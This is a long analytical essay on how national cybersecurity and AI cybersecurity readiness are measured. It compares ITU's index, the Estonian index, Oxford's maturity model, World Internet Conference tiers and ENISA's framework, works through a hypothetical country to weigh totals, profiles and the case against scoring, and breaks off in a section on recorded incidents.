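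This openness has a price. If a country meets a criterion but the evidence isn't public, it gets no points, as the e-Governance Academy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. ITU, which promises confidentiality, can give credit for an internal document that the academy would never see. The public-evidence rule may also distort the overall picture. Lani reports a global average of 76.6% for the protection of personal data, against 31.8% for cyber crisis management and 38.1% for military cyber defence, and takes the low figures to mean that governments have developed these areas least. That is probably true in part. But a data protection law has to be public to work, while a government has good reasons to keep a military cyber unit or a crisis plan quiet. (Secrecy would do less to explain the 38.0% for research and development.)

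The published links let a reader check whether Germany has an action plan, but not whether countries with action plans recover faster from attacks. This evidence supports a narrower claim than the e-Governance Academy made when it relaunched the index in 2023 and advertised it as the most comprehensive tool for measuring countries' cyber resilience.

### Two indices that agree

Lange and colleagues compared the 2020 edition of ITU's index with National Cyber Security Index scores retrieved in June 2024 and found a correlation of 0.85 out of a possible 1. If a score depended mostly on its builder's choices, indices built on different choices should correlate less closely.

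ITU relies mainly on confidential questionnaires completed by governments, while the other organisation relies mainly on public documents. They also use different indicators and weights, yet they broadly agree on which countries score high and which score low. This agreement supports the case for a single score, because it should have been weaker if many governments had badly inflated their answers to ITU while others had been honest.

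Most of the agreement may come from easy comparisons, though. In ITU's 2020 scores, the middle half of all countries ranged from 17.1 to 88.8, and any sensible index will separate countries that far apart. ITU's index hardly separates rich countries. The 38 OECD members averaged 91.2, and all but five were in the top quarter worldwide. The Estonian index spreads them out more. Lange and colleagues suggest this is because ITU needs governments to take part, so it asks about practices that governments already agree are good, and countries that agree on a practice tend to have adopted it. A worldwide correlation of 0.85 is therefore weak evidence that the two indices would rank any two OECD members in the same order.

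The agreement also does not show that either index measures security. Suppose that both mainly measure how much documentation a government has produced, that each correlates at 0.92 with that amount, and that their errors are unrelated. The two indices will then correlate at 0.92 × 0.92, or about 0.85, as observed. They will agree this well whether or not documentation is related to real security. If the amount of documentation correlates at only 0.3 with real security, and security has no other connection to the indices, each index will correlate with security at 0.92 × 0.3, or about 0.28. If the 0.3 were 0.9 instead, the figure would be about 0.83, and if it were 0, the figure would be 0.

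Lange and colleagues compare data from policy surveys and desk research to knowing that someone owns the right exercise equipment without knowing whether they exercise. Assessors will usually agree on which measures a country has in place, even if they can't tell whether the country uses them. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) gives "A country that scores high in the GCI is more cybersecure" as an example of an incorrect statement about its Global Cybersecurity Index (GCI).

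### Catching neglect

Governments announce new strategies but rarely announce that an old one has lapsed. A repeated score can make the lapse visible. ITU wants to measure, among other things, how countries' commitments change over time. If Veldia scores 58 in three successive editions while its neighbours' scores rise, the opposition can ask in parliament why the country has not improved.

But the measure changes too. ITU admits that its revisions to the questions make editions harder to compare. The academy changed its indicators, weights and criteria for the version it has used since December 2023. It also updates its index continuously rather than in annual editions, so Veldia can lose a place on any given day just because another country's entry improved. Indices of AI readiness have the same problem, as China's jump in the Oxford Insights index showed.

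When the questions change, scoring one year under both the old rules and the new would let readers separate changes in the country from changes in the scoring. Statisticians do much the same when they revise a price index. Freezing the questions would be worse, because a questionnaire from 2015 would miss most of the ways AI has since changed cybersecurity.

Individual indicators can catch neglect without being combined into a single score. The e-Governance Academy accepts a national strategy only while it is valid, and an action plan only if it is valid and no more than five years old. A government that does nothing will eventually lose those points. This is a good argument for repeated scoring, but the minister gets useful information from the indicator that dropped to zero, while the total only gives her a reason to look for it.

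### The demand for a number

Governments do seem to pay attention to these scores, though that attention may not make anyone more secure. ITU reports that 99 countries submitted questionnaires for the first edition of its index and 152 for the fifth, and that member states are building metrics from the index into their national plans. *Proposals for the revision of Resolution 130* (2022), from the Regional Commonwealth in the field of Communications, a group of mostly post-Soviet states, credits the index with "a significant contribution". ITU and its members are not neutral, but a government that didn't care about the result probably wouldn't answer 83 questions with evidence.

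A score can also draw attention to the wrong claim. When the 2024 edition appeared, Computer Weekly reported that the new tiers ranked countries by how prepared they were to defend themselves, which is close to the reading that ITU rules out. An aggregator would say that a slightly wrong story about national cybersecurity is better than none, and the European Commission and OECD handbook does treat composites as a way to start a discussion. That defence works for newspaper readers, but not for a finance ministry that used the tier to decide how much to spend.

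ITU's move from ranks to tiers is the best test of how much people want a ranking. ITU set out to build one and called the index a "benchmark ranking" in an early questionnaire. At a development conference in Kigali in 2022, its members turned against the idea and adopted ITU's *Mechanisms for enhancing cooperation on cybersecurity, including countering and combating spam* (2022), which instructed the agency to present countries in tiers instead of individual ranks. ITU's top decision-making conference repeated the instruction in Bucharest later that year. The resolution (ITU, 2022) gives the reason as a wish "to more accurately reflect the development of cybersecurity" in member states.

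Accuracy is a good reason to group countries into tiers instead of ranking them. In 2018 the economist Martin Ravallion made a similar complaint about the World Bank's Doing Business index, which ranked countries on business regulation. In a comment that a European Commission training presentation reproduces, he wrote that there was huge uncertainty in the middle 80% of the rankings and that only the top and bottom seemed reliable. Governments may also have preferred tiers because they didn't want to explain a poor rank. In the 2024 edition, ITU placed 46 countries in the top tier without ranking them against each other.

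ITU dropped the ranks from its index but still released overall scores. The e-Governance Academy, which shows each country's ITU result alongside the result from its own index, used those scores to rank the countries so that the two indices would stay comparable. It tells readers that the ranking is its own calculation and that ITU does not endorse it.

One rebuilt ranking is weak evidence of what the public wants, particularly when the organisation that rebuilt it produces indexes itself. But the academy already had 49 indicators with the evidence attached, and it evidently thought its readers would also want to know how countries ranked in somebody else's index. Aggregators can fairly conclude that ranks will circulate whether or not the original builder publishes them, and that the builder is best placed to publish them with honest ranges of error. That doesn't show that the order means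 much, because sorting by score brings back the small differences that tiers hide.

ITU is keeping tiers for its sixth edition. It scheduled data collection for August to December 2026 and tentatively plans to release the report in late 2027. If the report includes the scores, anyone will be able to rank the countries quickly.

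## The case for a detailed profile with no total

Some organisations that assess national readiness do not combine their results into a total. GCSCC published its 59 indicators of AI cybersecurity readiness in March 2026 without a formula for combining them. In November the World Internet Conference rated 24 countries on how prepared they are to govern frontier AI, meaning the most capable models and the systems built on them. It gave no country a total, although Zeng Yi, one of the assessment's three co-leads, had earlier led the Global Index for AI Safety, which scores countries out of 100.

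On this view, it makes sense to ask whether Veldia's incident team can do its job and whether its cybercrime law covers cloned voices, but much less sense to ask how many points for one should equal a point for the other.

### Why the parts should stay separate

If Veldia can't restore its tax assistant after an attack, neither a good data protection law nor another awareness campaign will restore it. The parts of readiness often depend on each other rather than substitute for each other. GCSCC's *Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model for Nations (CMM) 2021 Edition* (2021), the older framework behind the AI metric, includes some of these dependencies in its requirements. For instance, a country can't reach the middle stage for government awareness-raising unless its campaign's content links explicitly to the national cybersecurity strategy.

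This premise doesn't rule out every total. Weak areas lower a geometric mean more than they lower an ordinary average, and an index builder could go further and score each country by its weakest area.

Differences between countries are a bigger problem for aggregators. Veldia has large banks and should worry about fraud, while a country with few banks and one undersea cable should worry about the cable. Any single set of weights will be wrong for at least one of them. GCSCC allows for this in the fourth of its five stages. A country reaches that stage by choosing which parts of an area matter most in its circumstances, so two countries could both reach it by making opposite choices. Totals are mainly useful for comparing countries, and if an aggregator gave each country its own weights, the totals would no longer measure the same thing.

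A total score can also hide the gap a government has to fix. If a minister has to read the published detail to find that gap, the total hasn't saved her much work.

### How Oxford reviews a country

The Capacity Maturity Model covers five dimensions: policy and strategy, culture and society, knowledge and capabilities, law and regulation, and standards and technologies. GCSCC divides these into 23 factors with almost 800 indicators. Most factors have several aspects, and reviewers place the country at one of five stages on each aspect.

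| Stage | What reviewers find |
|---|---|
| Start-up | Early discussions at most, and no concrete action |
| Formative | Some activity, perhaps new or disorganised |
| Established | The required measures are in place, and evidence shows they work |
| Strategic | The country has set priorities that fit its circumstances |
| Dynamic | The country can change its strategy quickly as threats change |

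A country reaches a stage only if it can produce evidence for every indicator in it. If the established stage of some aspect has six indicators and Veldia can document only five, Veldia stays at the formative stage, no matter how well it does on those five.

The evidence comes mainly from focus groups. After some desk research, researchers spend three or four days in the country meeting groups of officials, police, academics, banks, telecoms companies and others. According to GCSCC's *CMM Deployment Methodology*, they use groups rather than interviews because participants defend and criticise each other's accounts, and the researchers push them towards a consensus on each indicator. The researchers ask for evidence, record the sessions if everyone agrees, and sort what people said by indicator. They then check doubtful points against documents, since participants may not know, for example,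 whether their country has signed a data protection convention.

Weisser Harris, Wallace and colleagues add in *Global Overview of existing national cyber capacity Assessment Tools (GOAT)* that the schedule collects evidence on each dimension at least twice, from different people. A technical board reviews the report, and the government comments on it and decides whether to publish it. The model has no weights and produces no ranking.

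A focus group can bring out facts that nobody would publish on a website. An incident responder might mention, for example, that nobody has ever switched on the backup site. But she has to say so in front of others, who may include the people responsible for it, and the group can settle on a version that embarrasses nobody. Requiring evidence reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

Governments seem to use the results. An independent evaluation of a sample of reviews in 2020 found that the reviews had increased collaboration within governments and funding for cybersecurity. North Macedonia, Lithuania and Georgia were among the countries that cited the model as a foundation for their strategy or policy. This account comes from Weisser Harris, who works at GCSCC, and colleagues, but it is reasonable evidence that a government can act on a profile without a total. Researchers have separately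 used the model's data to test whether countries at higher stages suffer less harm.

### What the 59 AI indicators require

The AI metric is narrower and newer. GCSCC developed it over two years, consulting more than 200 experts and deploying it in three countries. Its ten areas are strategy and governance, incident response, legislation and law enforcement, regulation, standards and the marketplace, organisational practices, awareness, trust in digital services, education, and defence and intelligence. The published document has no stages or weights.

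The indicators differ a lot in how much they demand. Some require only that somebody has thought about a problem, while others require that something is in place, or that it works:

| What the indicator requires | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has assessed, reviewed or taken account of something | 18 | The country has considered whether new uses of AI create new kinds of critical infrastructure |
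| Something is in place or under way | 28 | A national governance structure covers both AI and cybersecurity |
| Something is effective or adequate, or people know and do what they should | 13 | Victims of AI-enabled crime have effective ways to report it |

This sorting takes some judgement. Where an indicator has two parts, the table classifies it by the more demanding one, ignoring changes required only if a country finds them necessary. Another reader might move half a dozen indicators, but would probably still find that only a minority are about whether anything works. Of the 13 in the bottom row, five concern awareness, trust or habits, and one covers the national incident response system's ability to manage AI risks. None of the 59 indicators mentions an exercise.

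The large number of "considered" indicators follows partly from the premise that countries' needs differ. A country satisfies the indicator on cybercrime law by reviewing its legislation with AI in mind and changing it "if determined to be necessary in the national legal context". That is sensible for a country whose old fraud law already covers cloned voices. But Veldia also satisfies the indicator if its lawyers review the law and wrongly conclude that it needs no changes. Because the metric allows for national circumstances, it also lets a government decide whether its own measures are adequate, unless someone in the workshop objects.

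The workshops have been short. GCSCC's *First Trial of AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric Completed in Mongolia* reports that the researchers used the metric there in a single day, and that a rapid assessment was one of their aims. GCSCC's *Advancing AI Cybersecurity Readiness* describes a second trial over two days in Cyprus in March 2025, and GCSCC held a third in Mexico. If one group worked through all 59 indicators in an eight-hour day, it would have about eight minutes for each. That may be enough to learn whether a ministry has thought about poisoned training data, but hardly enough to learn whether its staff would notice it. GCSCC says the output is a summary of the strengths and challenges that come up in discussion, which seems about right for a country starting to plan.

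### From 130 facts to 22 tiers

The World Internet Conference used public documents instead of focus groups. Its researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each of the 24 countries, such as whether it has a national AI strategy. They grouped the answers under 22 secondary indicators in six dimensions, and gave each country a tier on every secondary indicator, from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D.

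The researchers gave each country the highest tier whose conditions it met, without counting or weighting the answers. Passing a rule didn't count as carrying it out, so where a question concerned implementation, they looked for a record of enforcement, incident response or an exercise between January 2024 and August 2026.

Incident reporting is a good example. It depends on six facts, shown here for Veldia and a neighbour:

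| Fact | Veldia | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1. There is an official channel for reporting AI incidents | Yes | No |
| 2. The law requires some organisations to report them | Yes | No |
| 3. Reporting covers near misses, where harm almost occurred | No | No |
| 4. Institutions have a formal way to share incident information or notify the public | No | No |
| 5. Since 2024, officials have published a record of receiving or handling a specific incident | No | Yes |
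| 6. Officials have responded to a domestic incident listed in a public database | No | No |

The conditions for each tier are:

- **S:** facts 1, 2, 4 and 5, and at least one of 3 and 6
- **A:** facts 1, 2 and 5
- **B:** at least one of facts 1, 2 and 4, or both 5 and 6
- **C:** at least one of facts 5 and 6
- **D:** the conditions for C are not met

Veldia has a channel and a legal duty but no published record of an incident, so it gets a B. It would get an A if it published an account of one incident it has handled. This grading improves on a count of laws because Veldia cannot get above a B by passing more laws.

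The lower tiers are odder, because a country with only a law ranks above one that has handled an incident. The neighbour has dealt with an incident and gets a C, while Veldia would still get a B if it closed its reporting channel and kept only the law.

The 24 countries did much better on some indicators than on others. The World Internet Conference treats S and A as "relatively stable arrangements", and these shares of countries had them:

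| Indicator | Share in S or A | What a country needs for an A |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two thirds | National AI standards, participating membership of the international AI standards committee, and a certification scheme, recent update or published plan |
| Monitoring risks | About two thirds | An official body responsible for monitoring, a risk report, and either regular reports or a recent warning |
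| Responding to incidents | Around 40% | An emergency plan covering AI, arrangements for coordination, review or recovery, and a recent exercise or real response |
| Sharing information and exercising across borders | Under 30% | A recent multinational exercise with an AI scenario, and a sharing agreement or joint warning |
| Reporting incidents | About a quarter | A channel, a legal duty and a published record of an incident |
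| Controlling deployment | About a fifth | Approval or risk-reduction rules, a way to stop a system, and a recent case of a regulator stopping or restricting one |

Only about six of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents. The worldwide share is probably lower, because the researchers chose the sample partly for the availability of public information, and 13 of the 24 are high-income countries. The lack of reporting is a problem for measurement as well as safety, because governments that don't collect incident reports can't supply the outcome data needed to test whether readiness scores are meaningful.

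### Weights by another name

In that table, countries do best on standards, where an A requires documents and a membership. They do worst on controlling deployment, where an A requires a regulator to have stopped or restricted a system since 2024. A country whose developers never gave the regulator a reason to intervene couldn't get above a B. Some of the gap between two thirds and one fifth must reflect how hard each A is to get, rather than how good countries are at each task. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that governments find writing rules easier than applying them.

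Conditions like these affect a country's result just as weights would. Under the incident-reporting rules, a published record raises a country by a whole tier if it has both a law and a channel, but adds nothing if it has only a law. The result also depends on what the researchers chose to count. They excluded general cybersecurity and data protection rules that don't mention AI. If Veldia's neighbour required hospitals to report every cyberattack, including attacks on their AI systems, it would still get a No for the legal duty unless the rule mentioned AI.

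Tiers can hide gaps, just as totals do. The grade for incident reporting depends on six yes-or-no facts, and 50 of the 64 possible combinations of answers give a B, though many combinations are unlikely in practice, such as covering near misses without any reporting. One country with a B might have only a law, while another has everything except a published case, so the two would need quite different advice.

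Defenders of profiles can reasonably reply that each rule combines facts about a single job, so people can debate it by asking how that job gets done. A duty to report incidents, for example, is plainly incomplete without a channel for reporting them. Nobody has a comparable account of how incident reporting combines with university courses. The conference also prints its rules in full, so a critic can point to the rule that puts the neighbour below Veldia and propose a better one. Some tools without a ranking are less open. Weisser Harris and colleagues describe a World Bank assessment of cybercrime capacity that has 115 indicators and no score or rank, and whose weights are secret to prevent manipulation.

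I think the reply succeeds, but it changes the claim.

 Profile builders do combine facts, and they differ from aggregators over where to stop.

### When no evidence turns up

A No in the World Internet Conference's assessment means that the researchers found no evidence of an arrangement in the sources they searched. The conference acknowledges that the arrangement may still exist, but the tier rules treat it as absent. Like the public-evidence rule of the National Cyber Security Index, this penalises governments that are secretive or have poor websites.

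If a country doesn't publicize its exercises, a profile lowers only its tier for exercises, and a reader can guess why. In a total, the reader couldn't tell the points lost this way from points lost for any other reason.

The simplest remedy would be to mark "not found" separately from "known to be absent". Another is to use focus groups, as Oxford does, because participants can describe arrangements that their government doesn't publicise. But outsiders see the results only if the government agrees. Governments with embarrassing reviews are presumably less likely to agree, so the published ones may give too favourable a picture.

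### Adding up anyway

Readers can still total the tiers in a profile themselves. Suppose one country has 11 S tiers and 11 Ds, while another has 22 Bs. If a reader gives S four points, A three and so on down to zero for D, the countries tie at 44. If the reader counts tiers of A or better, as the conference's charts do, the first country wins by 11 to 0. If the reader counts tiers of B or better, the second wins by 22 to 11.

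In this example, three reasonable methods give three different results, and the tiers provide no basis for choosing among them. That supports leaving out a total, although aggregators could say it is why a competent builder should do the adding.

The conference does some aggregating, although it states that its results "are not aggregated into dimension scores, overall country scores or rankings" and lists countries alphabetically within income groups. It reports that high-income countries have higher "overall readiness", and mentions countries whose overall readiness is similar. Its charts also pool the tiers within each dimension, counting every indicator equally. Some aggregation is apparently hard to avoid when writing about 22 ratings for 24 countries.

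The *National Capabilities Assessment Framework 2.0* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is a voluntary tool for EU governments to assess themselves on cybersecurity in general. It has 20 objectives, such as closing the skills gap and managing crises, and 871 questions specific to them. For each objective, a country receives a level from 1 to 5. To reach a level, it must answer yes to every required question for that level and all lower ones. A second figure gives the share of all questions answered yes, so that a country stuck on one requirement can still see its progress. Results stay private unless the government publishes them, which removes most of the motive to exaggerate but also prevents any outside check. Greece, Italy and Luxembourg piloted a draft and found it useful, though Italy and Luxembourg wanted it simpler.

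ENISA averages the levels across objectives. It considered using the level of the least mature objective instead, but decided that this would hide progress elsewhere. Suppose Veldia is at level 4 on 19 objectives and level 1 on crisis management. Its average is 3.85, which sounds fine, and its minimum is 1. If it raises three of its strong objectives to level 5, the average rises to 4.0 and the minimum stays at 1. The minister can't see from either number alone both that Veldia is improving and that it can't manage a crisis, but can see both from the list of 20 levels. ENISA itself recommends reporting by objective for more precise insights.

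The average also depends on what a country chooses to assess. In ENISA's own example, a government assesses three of the five objectives in a group and gets levels 2, 4 and 4. The average is 2 if the two unassessed objectives count as zero, and 3.3 if they are excluded. This difference does little harm in a private document whose readers know what they left out, but it would matter much more in a published ranking.

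Profiles are weakest at comparing countries overall. A donor with money for incident response can look at that line for each country and ignore the other 21. But a foreign ministry that wants to know which of two countries is readier will get a clear answer only if one does at least as well as the other on every indicator. Supporters of profiles reply that the question has no answer until the ministry explains what the countries should be ready for. They are usually right, but their reply is less persuasive when Veldia trails its neighbour on 20 indicators and leads on two minor ones, because Veldia would come out behind under almost any sensible weights. A publisher could still say so in a sentence without scoring either country.

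## The case against scoring readiness at all

Some objections to readiness scores also apply to profiles, which list ratings without a total. An assessor writing a profile of Veldia still grades its incident reporting, mostly from documents. If she can't see whether a defence works, it makes little difference whether she adds up her ratings or lists them separately.

The argument against scoring combines three claims. First, surveys of governments record laws and agencies, because those are easy to verify, but not whether the defences work. Second, attackers choose where to strike, so a country's average strength is the wrong measure. Third, an index built on agreed good practice can't distinguish between countries that all follow it. If all three hold, a score provides little information about readiness, and publishing it does harm because readers will mistake it for a measure of security.

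Few writers conclude that readiness should not be scored at all. Lange and colleagues provide most of the material for that conclusion but do not draw it. Ravallion (2012), in *Mashup Indices of Development*, an article in a World Bank journal, uses "mashup index" for a composite whose builder can pick almost any variables and weights, because no theory constrains the choice. After more than 20 pages of criticism, he writes that the lesson is not to abandon such indices. A paper from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, *Five tests for risk-based approaches to national cybersecurity in resource-constrained environments* (2022), comes closer, describing the world as "nowhere near an agreed way of assessing what good cybersecurity looks like".

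The Oxford paper's evidence is that rankings vary widely. ITU's index put China 33rd, while the National Cyber Power Index from Harvard's Belfer Center put it second. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the two indices have different aims. The Harvard index covers 30 countries and combines 32 indicators of governments' intentions with 27 of their capabilities, according to the summary quoted in Schneier's *Ranking National Cyber Power* (2020). A government can be powerful in cyberspace and still lack many of the measures on ITU's list. Indices with more similar aims agree much better, as the correlation of 0.85 between ITU's scores and the Estonian ones showed.

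### Laws are easier to find than working defences

A researcher can confirm in an afternoon that Veldia has a cybercrime law. To learn whether prosecutors use it, she would need court records, interviews and probably help from people the findings might embarrass. Lange and colleagues write that policy surveys and desk research therefore tend to focus on easily verified facts, but that the effect of a law or agency depends on political will and enforcement resources. They also warn of "isomorphic mimicry", in which a government copies the outward form of good practice without the spending or effort it requires.

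The clearest evidence of how far practice can differ from rules on paper comes from business regulation. Ravallion cites a study by Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett, who compared African countries' formal rules with what firms reported experiencing and found virtually no correlation. Experiences differed more between firms in the same country than the formal rules differed between countries, which may reflect private deals that let some firms get around the rules. That explanation doesn't transfer directly to cybersecurity, where an incident team is more likely to fall short because it has no staff. But the lack of correlation is still a reason to be cautious about treating formal rules as a proxy for practice.

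In cybersecurity, ITU counted 110 countries with a framework for adopting cybersecurity standards. Its 2024 report also includes measurements by the company Dreamlab Technologies of how widely internet providers use DNSSEC, a standard that lets a computer check that it has received a website's genuine address. The share was about 11% in Europe, 1.5% in Asia and the Pacific, and 0.4% in Africa. Only 1% to 4.6% of mail services encrypted their connections in the recommended way. These figures show that frameworks can be common while adoption stays very low, but because they are regional, they don't show whether countries with a framework do better than countries without one.

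The same report ends with questions for researchers, including which awareness campaigns work best and how effective government incentives are at developing the cybersecurity industry. ITU's index already gives countries credit for such campaigns and incentives, so a country can earn points for measures whose effect ITU regards as an open question.

However, Dreamlab's figures also weaken the sceptics' case, because nobody had to ask a government whether its country's providers use DNSSEC. The complaint about easy-to-verify facts applies to questionnaires and document searches, but an index builder could use other sources.

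### An attacker chooses the sector

Suppose each sector of a country is scored by the percentage of attacks it stops. Veldia scores 95 in nine sectors, including banking and energy. It scores 5 in the tenth, local government, because every town hall has installed an untested AI assistant with access to residents' files. Veldia's neighbour scores 70 in all ten.

| | Veldia | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
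| Arithmetic mean | 86 | 70 |
| Geometric mean | 71 | 70 |
| Chance that an attack on a randomly chosen sector succeeds | 14% | 30% |
| Chance that an attack on the weakest sector succeeds | 95% | 30% |

Veldia scores higher than its rival on both averages, even the geometric mean, which is supposed to penalise weak areas. That higher score is justified if attackers choose sectors without knowing which are weak. But an attacker who knows that its town halls are weak would find Veldia more than three times as easy to break into as its rival.

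Real attackers fall somewhere between choosing a sector at random and always finding the weak one. If they find the weak sector with probability p and otherwise choose at random, their chance of success in Veldia is 95p + 14(1 − p) per cent, or 14 + 81p. That exceeds the neighbour's 30% once p is above about 0.2, which makes Veldia the easier target despite its much higher score.

The average is also a poor guide to what Veldia should do next. Raising all nine strong sectors from 95 to 100 would add 4.5 points to the arithmetic mean, and so would raising local government from 5 to 50. But only the second would hinder an attacker who targets local government, cutting the attacker's chance of success from 95% to 50%.

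Index builders could notice such trade-offs but often don't. Ravallion calculated how much income the 2010 Human Development Index treated as equal to one extra year of life expectancy. The amount was almost $9,000 per person in the richest countries and about 50 cents in Zimbabwe. He doubts that anyone intended this, and the index's builders had apparently never examined the trade-offs in their formula.

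Attackers also adapt. Once Veldia fixes its town halls, they will look for another opening, perhaps in a sector or technology that the index doesn't cover. Lange and colleagues argue that any indicator may be highly relevant today and much less so when attackers change their methods. They want continuous reassessment, which an index published every three or four years can't provide.

Herley (2016) makes a deeper version of the objection in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. A break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure. Nobody can therefore refute the claim that a given measure is necessary for security, because that would require showing that a system without the measure is secure. Herley concludes that new information about attacks can only increase security requirements. For a readiness index, this would mean that builders have grounds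 to add questions whenever a new kind of attack appears, but never have conclusive grounds to drop an old one.

The weakest-point objection has a limit, though, because a country's minimum score stops being useful for security as the assessment gets finer. The minimum is the obvious replacement for the average, and Ravallion mentions a proposal by Segura and Moya to judge human development that way. With ten sectors, Veldia scores 5 and its neighbour 70, but with ten thousand organisations, both score close to 0 because each country surely has at least one organisation with almost no security.

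What an attacker can reach from the weak point also matters. Lange and colleagues note that poor security in one small firm can affect many others through a supply chain. If the town halls share a network with the tax office, the 5 is close to the truth about the whole government. If they are isolated, Veldia has a serious local problem and nine well-defended sectors. Plenty of attacks are also untargeted, such as malicious emails sent to millions of addresses, and an average summarizes readiness for those sensibly. So the objection rules out a plain average as a description of how a country would fare against a determined, well-informed attacker, but it doesn't rule out every possible score.

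### When every country scores well

In the 2020 edition of ITU's index, OECD members averaged 91.2, compared with a mean of 51.7 across all 194 countries, and 33 of the 38 members were in the top quarter. Most OECD members scored near full marks on each of the five pillars, and Lange and colleagues found the least variation in legal measures. A minister in one of these countries could learn little from the index beyond what she presumably already knew, that her country was rich and had the usual institutions.

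Lange and colleagues attribute this to a "good-practice conundrum", in which ITU asks about practices that governments already agree on and have mostly adopted. Sceptics can turn this into a dilemma. Capable governments will adopt a measure if there is good evidence that it works, so the indicator will soon stop distinguishing between them, but without such evidence the index's builder has little reason to award points for the measure.

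The bunching has grown. ITU placed 46 countries in its top tier in 2024 and calculates that only 30 would have qualified on their 2020 scores. The 46 countries' 2024 scores all lie within five points of each other, about the value of four average questions, so small errors can change a country's rank considerably. Georgia ranked 18th in the World Bank's Doing Business index, but Ravallion reports that Høyland, Moene and Willumsen, allowing for uncertainty, put its true rank anywhere between 11th and 59th.

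The dilemma applies only where governments can afford to do what they agree is sensible. Many can't, and worldwide the scores still vary enormously. Some of this variation reflects wealth, since 89% of high-income countries have a national incident response team, against 46% of low-income countries. But when ITU compared its scores with its measure of general digital development, it found many countries with weak digital infrastructure and active cybersecurity policies, and many with the reverse. The scores therefore provide some information beyond a country's level of development.

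Rich countries' scores don't have to bunch together. The Estonian index spreads OECD members out more, so ITU's questions are at least partly responsible for the bunching. Governments have hardly begun to agree on good practice for AI security, so a new index would probably separate even rich countries quite well. But its builder would face the other half of the dilemma, with little evidence about which measures deserve points.

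### What ITU tells its readers

ITU would not dispute much of this. Its guidance to readers of the 2024 edition says it is incorrect to call a high-scoring country more cybersecure. Readers can say instead that the country has more of the measures the index counts, or that it "demonstrates greater commitment to cybersecurity". In the report's foreword, Cosmas Zavazava, who directs ITU's development bureau, writes that "Simply committing to action is not enough". The guidance also says that a high score does not mean fewer attacks, and that the scores do not indicate how effective a country's measures are. On the legal pillar, ITU records whether laws and regulations exist, but not how they are applied or what effect they have.

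A good reply to the sceptics is that a measure of commitment can be valid as a measure of commitment. If ITU finds that Veldia has no incident response team, that is true and worth knowing, whatever it implies about Veldia's security. Most of the sceptical argument then becomes an objection to the index's name, which can be fixed by naming the index after what it measures.

However, labels seem to get lost in press coverage. In August 2026, Euronews' *Which countries have the best cyber security?* (2026) presented the Estonian index, which rates national capacities from public documents, as a ranking of the world's most cyber-secure nations, with Albania and Czechia at the top. The article added that major attacks often force the overhauls that move smaller states up the list. If so, a high rank may partly reflect how badly a country was hurt a few years earlier.

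### What would be left without scores

Despite their criticisms, Lange and colleagues call surveying and categorising governments' policies "a highly valuable activity", because nobody can find out whether a policy changes behaviour or reduces harm without comparable records of which countries have it. If every index closed, the researchers best placed to prove the sceptics right would lose much of their data. ITU likewise presents its scores as a complement to figures on attacks and vulnerabilities, so that readers can compare a country's efforts with its results.

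This argument supports the records rather than the scores. A sceptic could keep the whole catalogue, with its links to laws and strategies, and delete the points. The e-Governance Academy describes its index as essentially a global database where officials can look up how other countries have written a law or set up an agency. An official drafting Veldia's incident law could use the database just as well without total scores. But a catalogue needs contributors and readers, and the ranking may attract both.

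Defenders also argue that people will compare countries anyway, and that without scores they will rely on reputation and anecdote. Schneier, a security technologist, made roughly this argument about the Harvard ranking. He thought people should argue about its criteria and method, but was glad that someone was starting the conversation.

However, readers usually know that an anecdote is only an anecdote, while Ravallion suspects that many users think an index has some scientific status. He notes that how an index was built rarely gets as much scrutiny as the ranking it produces. There are also better alternatives to a total score than gossip. Ravallion argues that an index's components are usually more useful than the total for deciding where to spend money. The argument that people without scores would fall back on reputation and anecdote is strongest for those who must compare whole countries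 quickly, and fairly weak for everyone else.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Whether documents are a fair guide to working defences is an empirical question. Researchers could take thirty countries with similar incomes, score them from documents, and then have one outside team run the same exercise in each. If the countries with higher scores restored their systems faster, the sceptics would be wrong about surveys. If there was no relationship, a survey-based index would be a measure of commitment and nothing more. (Comparing scores with recorded incidents is another test, with complications of its own.)

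The claim about attackers is partly arithmetic and partly empirical. The arithmetic, in which an average of 86 conceals a 5, holds regardless of the evidence. But investigators can learn from past incidents how often attackers find the weakest sector and how far the damage spreads from there. In the Veldian example, the average misleads only if attackers find the weakest sector more than 20% of the time. That threshold may not apply to real countries, whose sectors differ in value as well as strength.

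Herley's asymmetry is a matter of logic, but it weakens the case for scoring less than it might seem to, because a readiness score doesn't have to certify that any country is secure. If testers try the same hundred attacks in two countries and succeed with sixty in one and twenty in the other, they have compared the countries using only observed security failures. The comparison holds only for the attacks they tried, which is a limitation when attackers are inventing new ones.

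Lange and colleagues have already settled how much rich countries' scores vary in the 2020 edition of ITU's index. For any other index, the same calculation takes a few minutes. Finding out whether the gaps mean anything would take longer, because a second team would have to score the same countries independently. If the two teams' scores for the same country differed by as much as the countries differed from each other, the spread would be mostly noise.

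The claim that publishing a score does more harm than good can also be tested, though people on both sides tend to argue it from intuition. An experimenter could give two groups of aid officials the same country files, include scores for only one group, and ask both where to spend a fixed budget. Experts who had worked in those countries could then judge which group chose better.

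## Whether national cybersecurity scores predict incidents

Several research teams have compared countries' cybersecurity scores with the harm those countries suffered, and the results depend heavily on what they counted as harm. *Cybersecurity Economics for Emerging Markets* (Vergara Cobos, 2024), a World Bank book, reports that about 70% of the cyber incidents disclosed between 2014 and 2023 hit high-income countries. Those countries had only about 21% of the world's internet users in 2023, so they recorded more than eight times as many incidents per user as other countries. *National-level risk assessment* (Lalonde Lévesque, Fernandez and colleagues, 2016) counted infected computers instead, and found an average infection rate of 10.4% in the most developed countries and 38.1% in the least developed.

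Rich countries also tend to score higher on readiness indices, so wealth could explain most of any link between higher scores and more disclosed incidents or fewer infections. Someone who ignored wealth might wrongly conclude that readiness attracts attacks or prevents infections, depending on which measure they used.

### How better defences can go with more recorded incidents

An incident enters a database only if somebody attempts an attack, the attack succeeds, the victim notices it and somebody discloses it. So for any country:

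recorded incidents = attempts × share that succeed × share detected × share disclosed

Better defences lower the share that succeed. But readiness also includes the ability to detect attacks, and better detection raises the number on record. Suppose Veldia and its neighbour have the following year:

| | Veldia | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attacks attempted | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that succeed | 1% | 5% |
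| Successful attacks | 100 | 50 |
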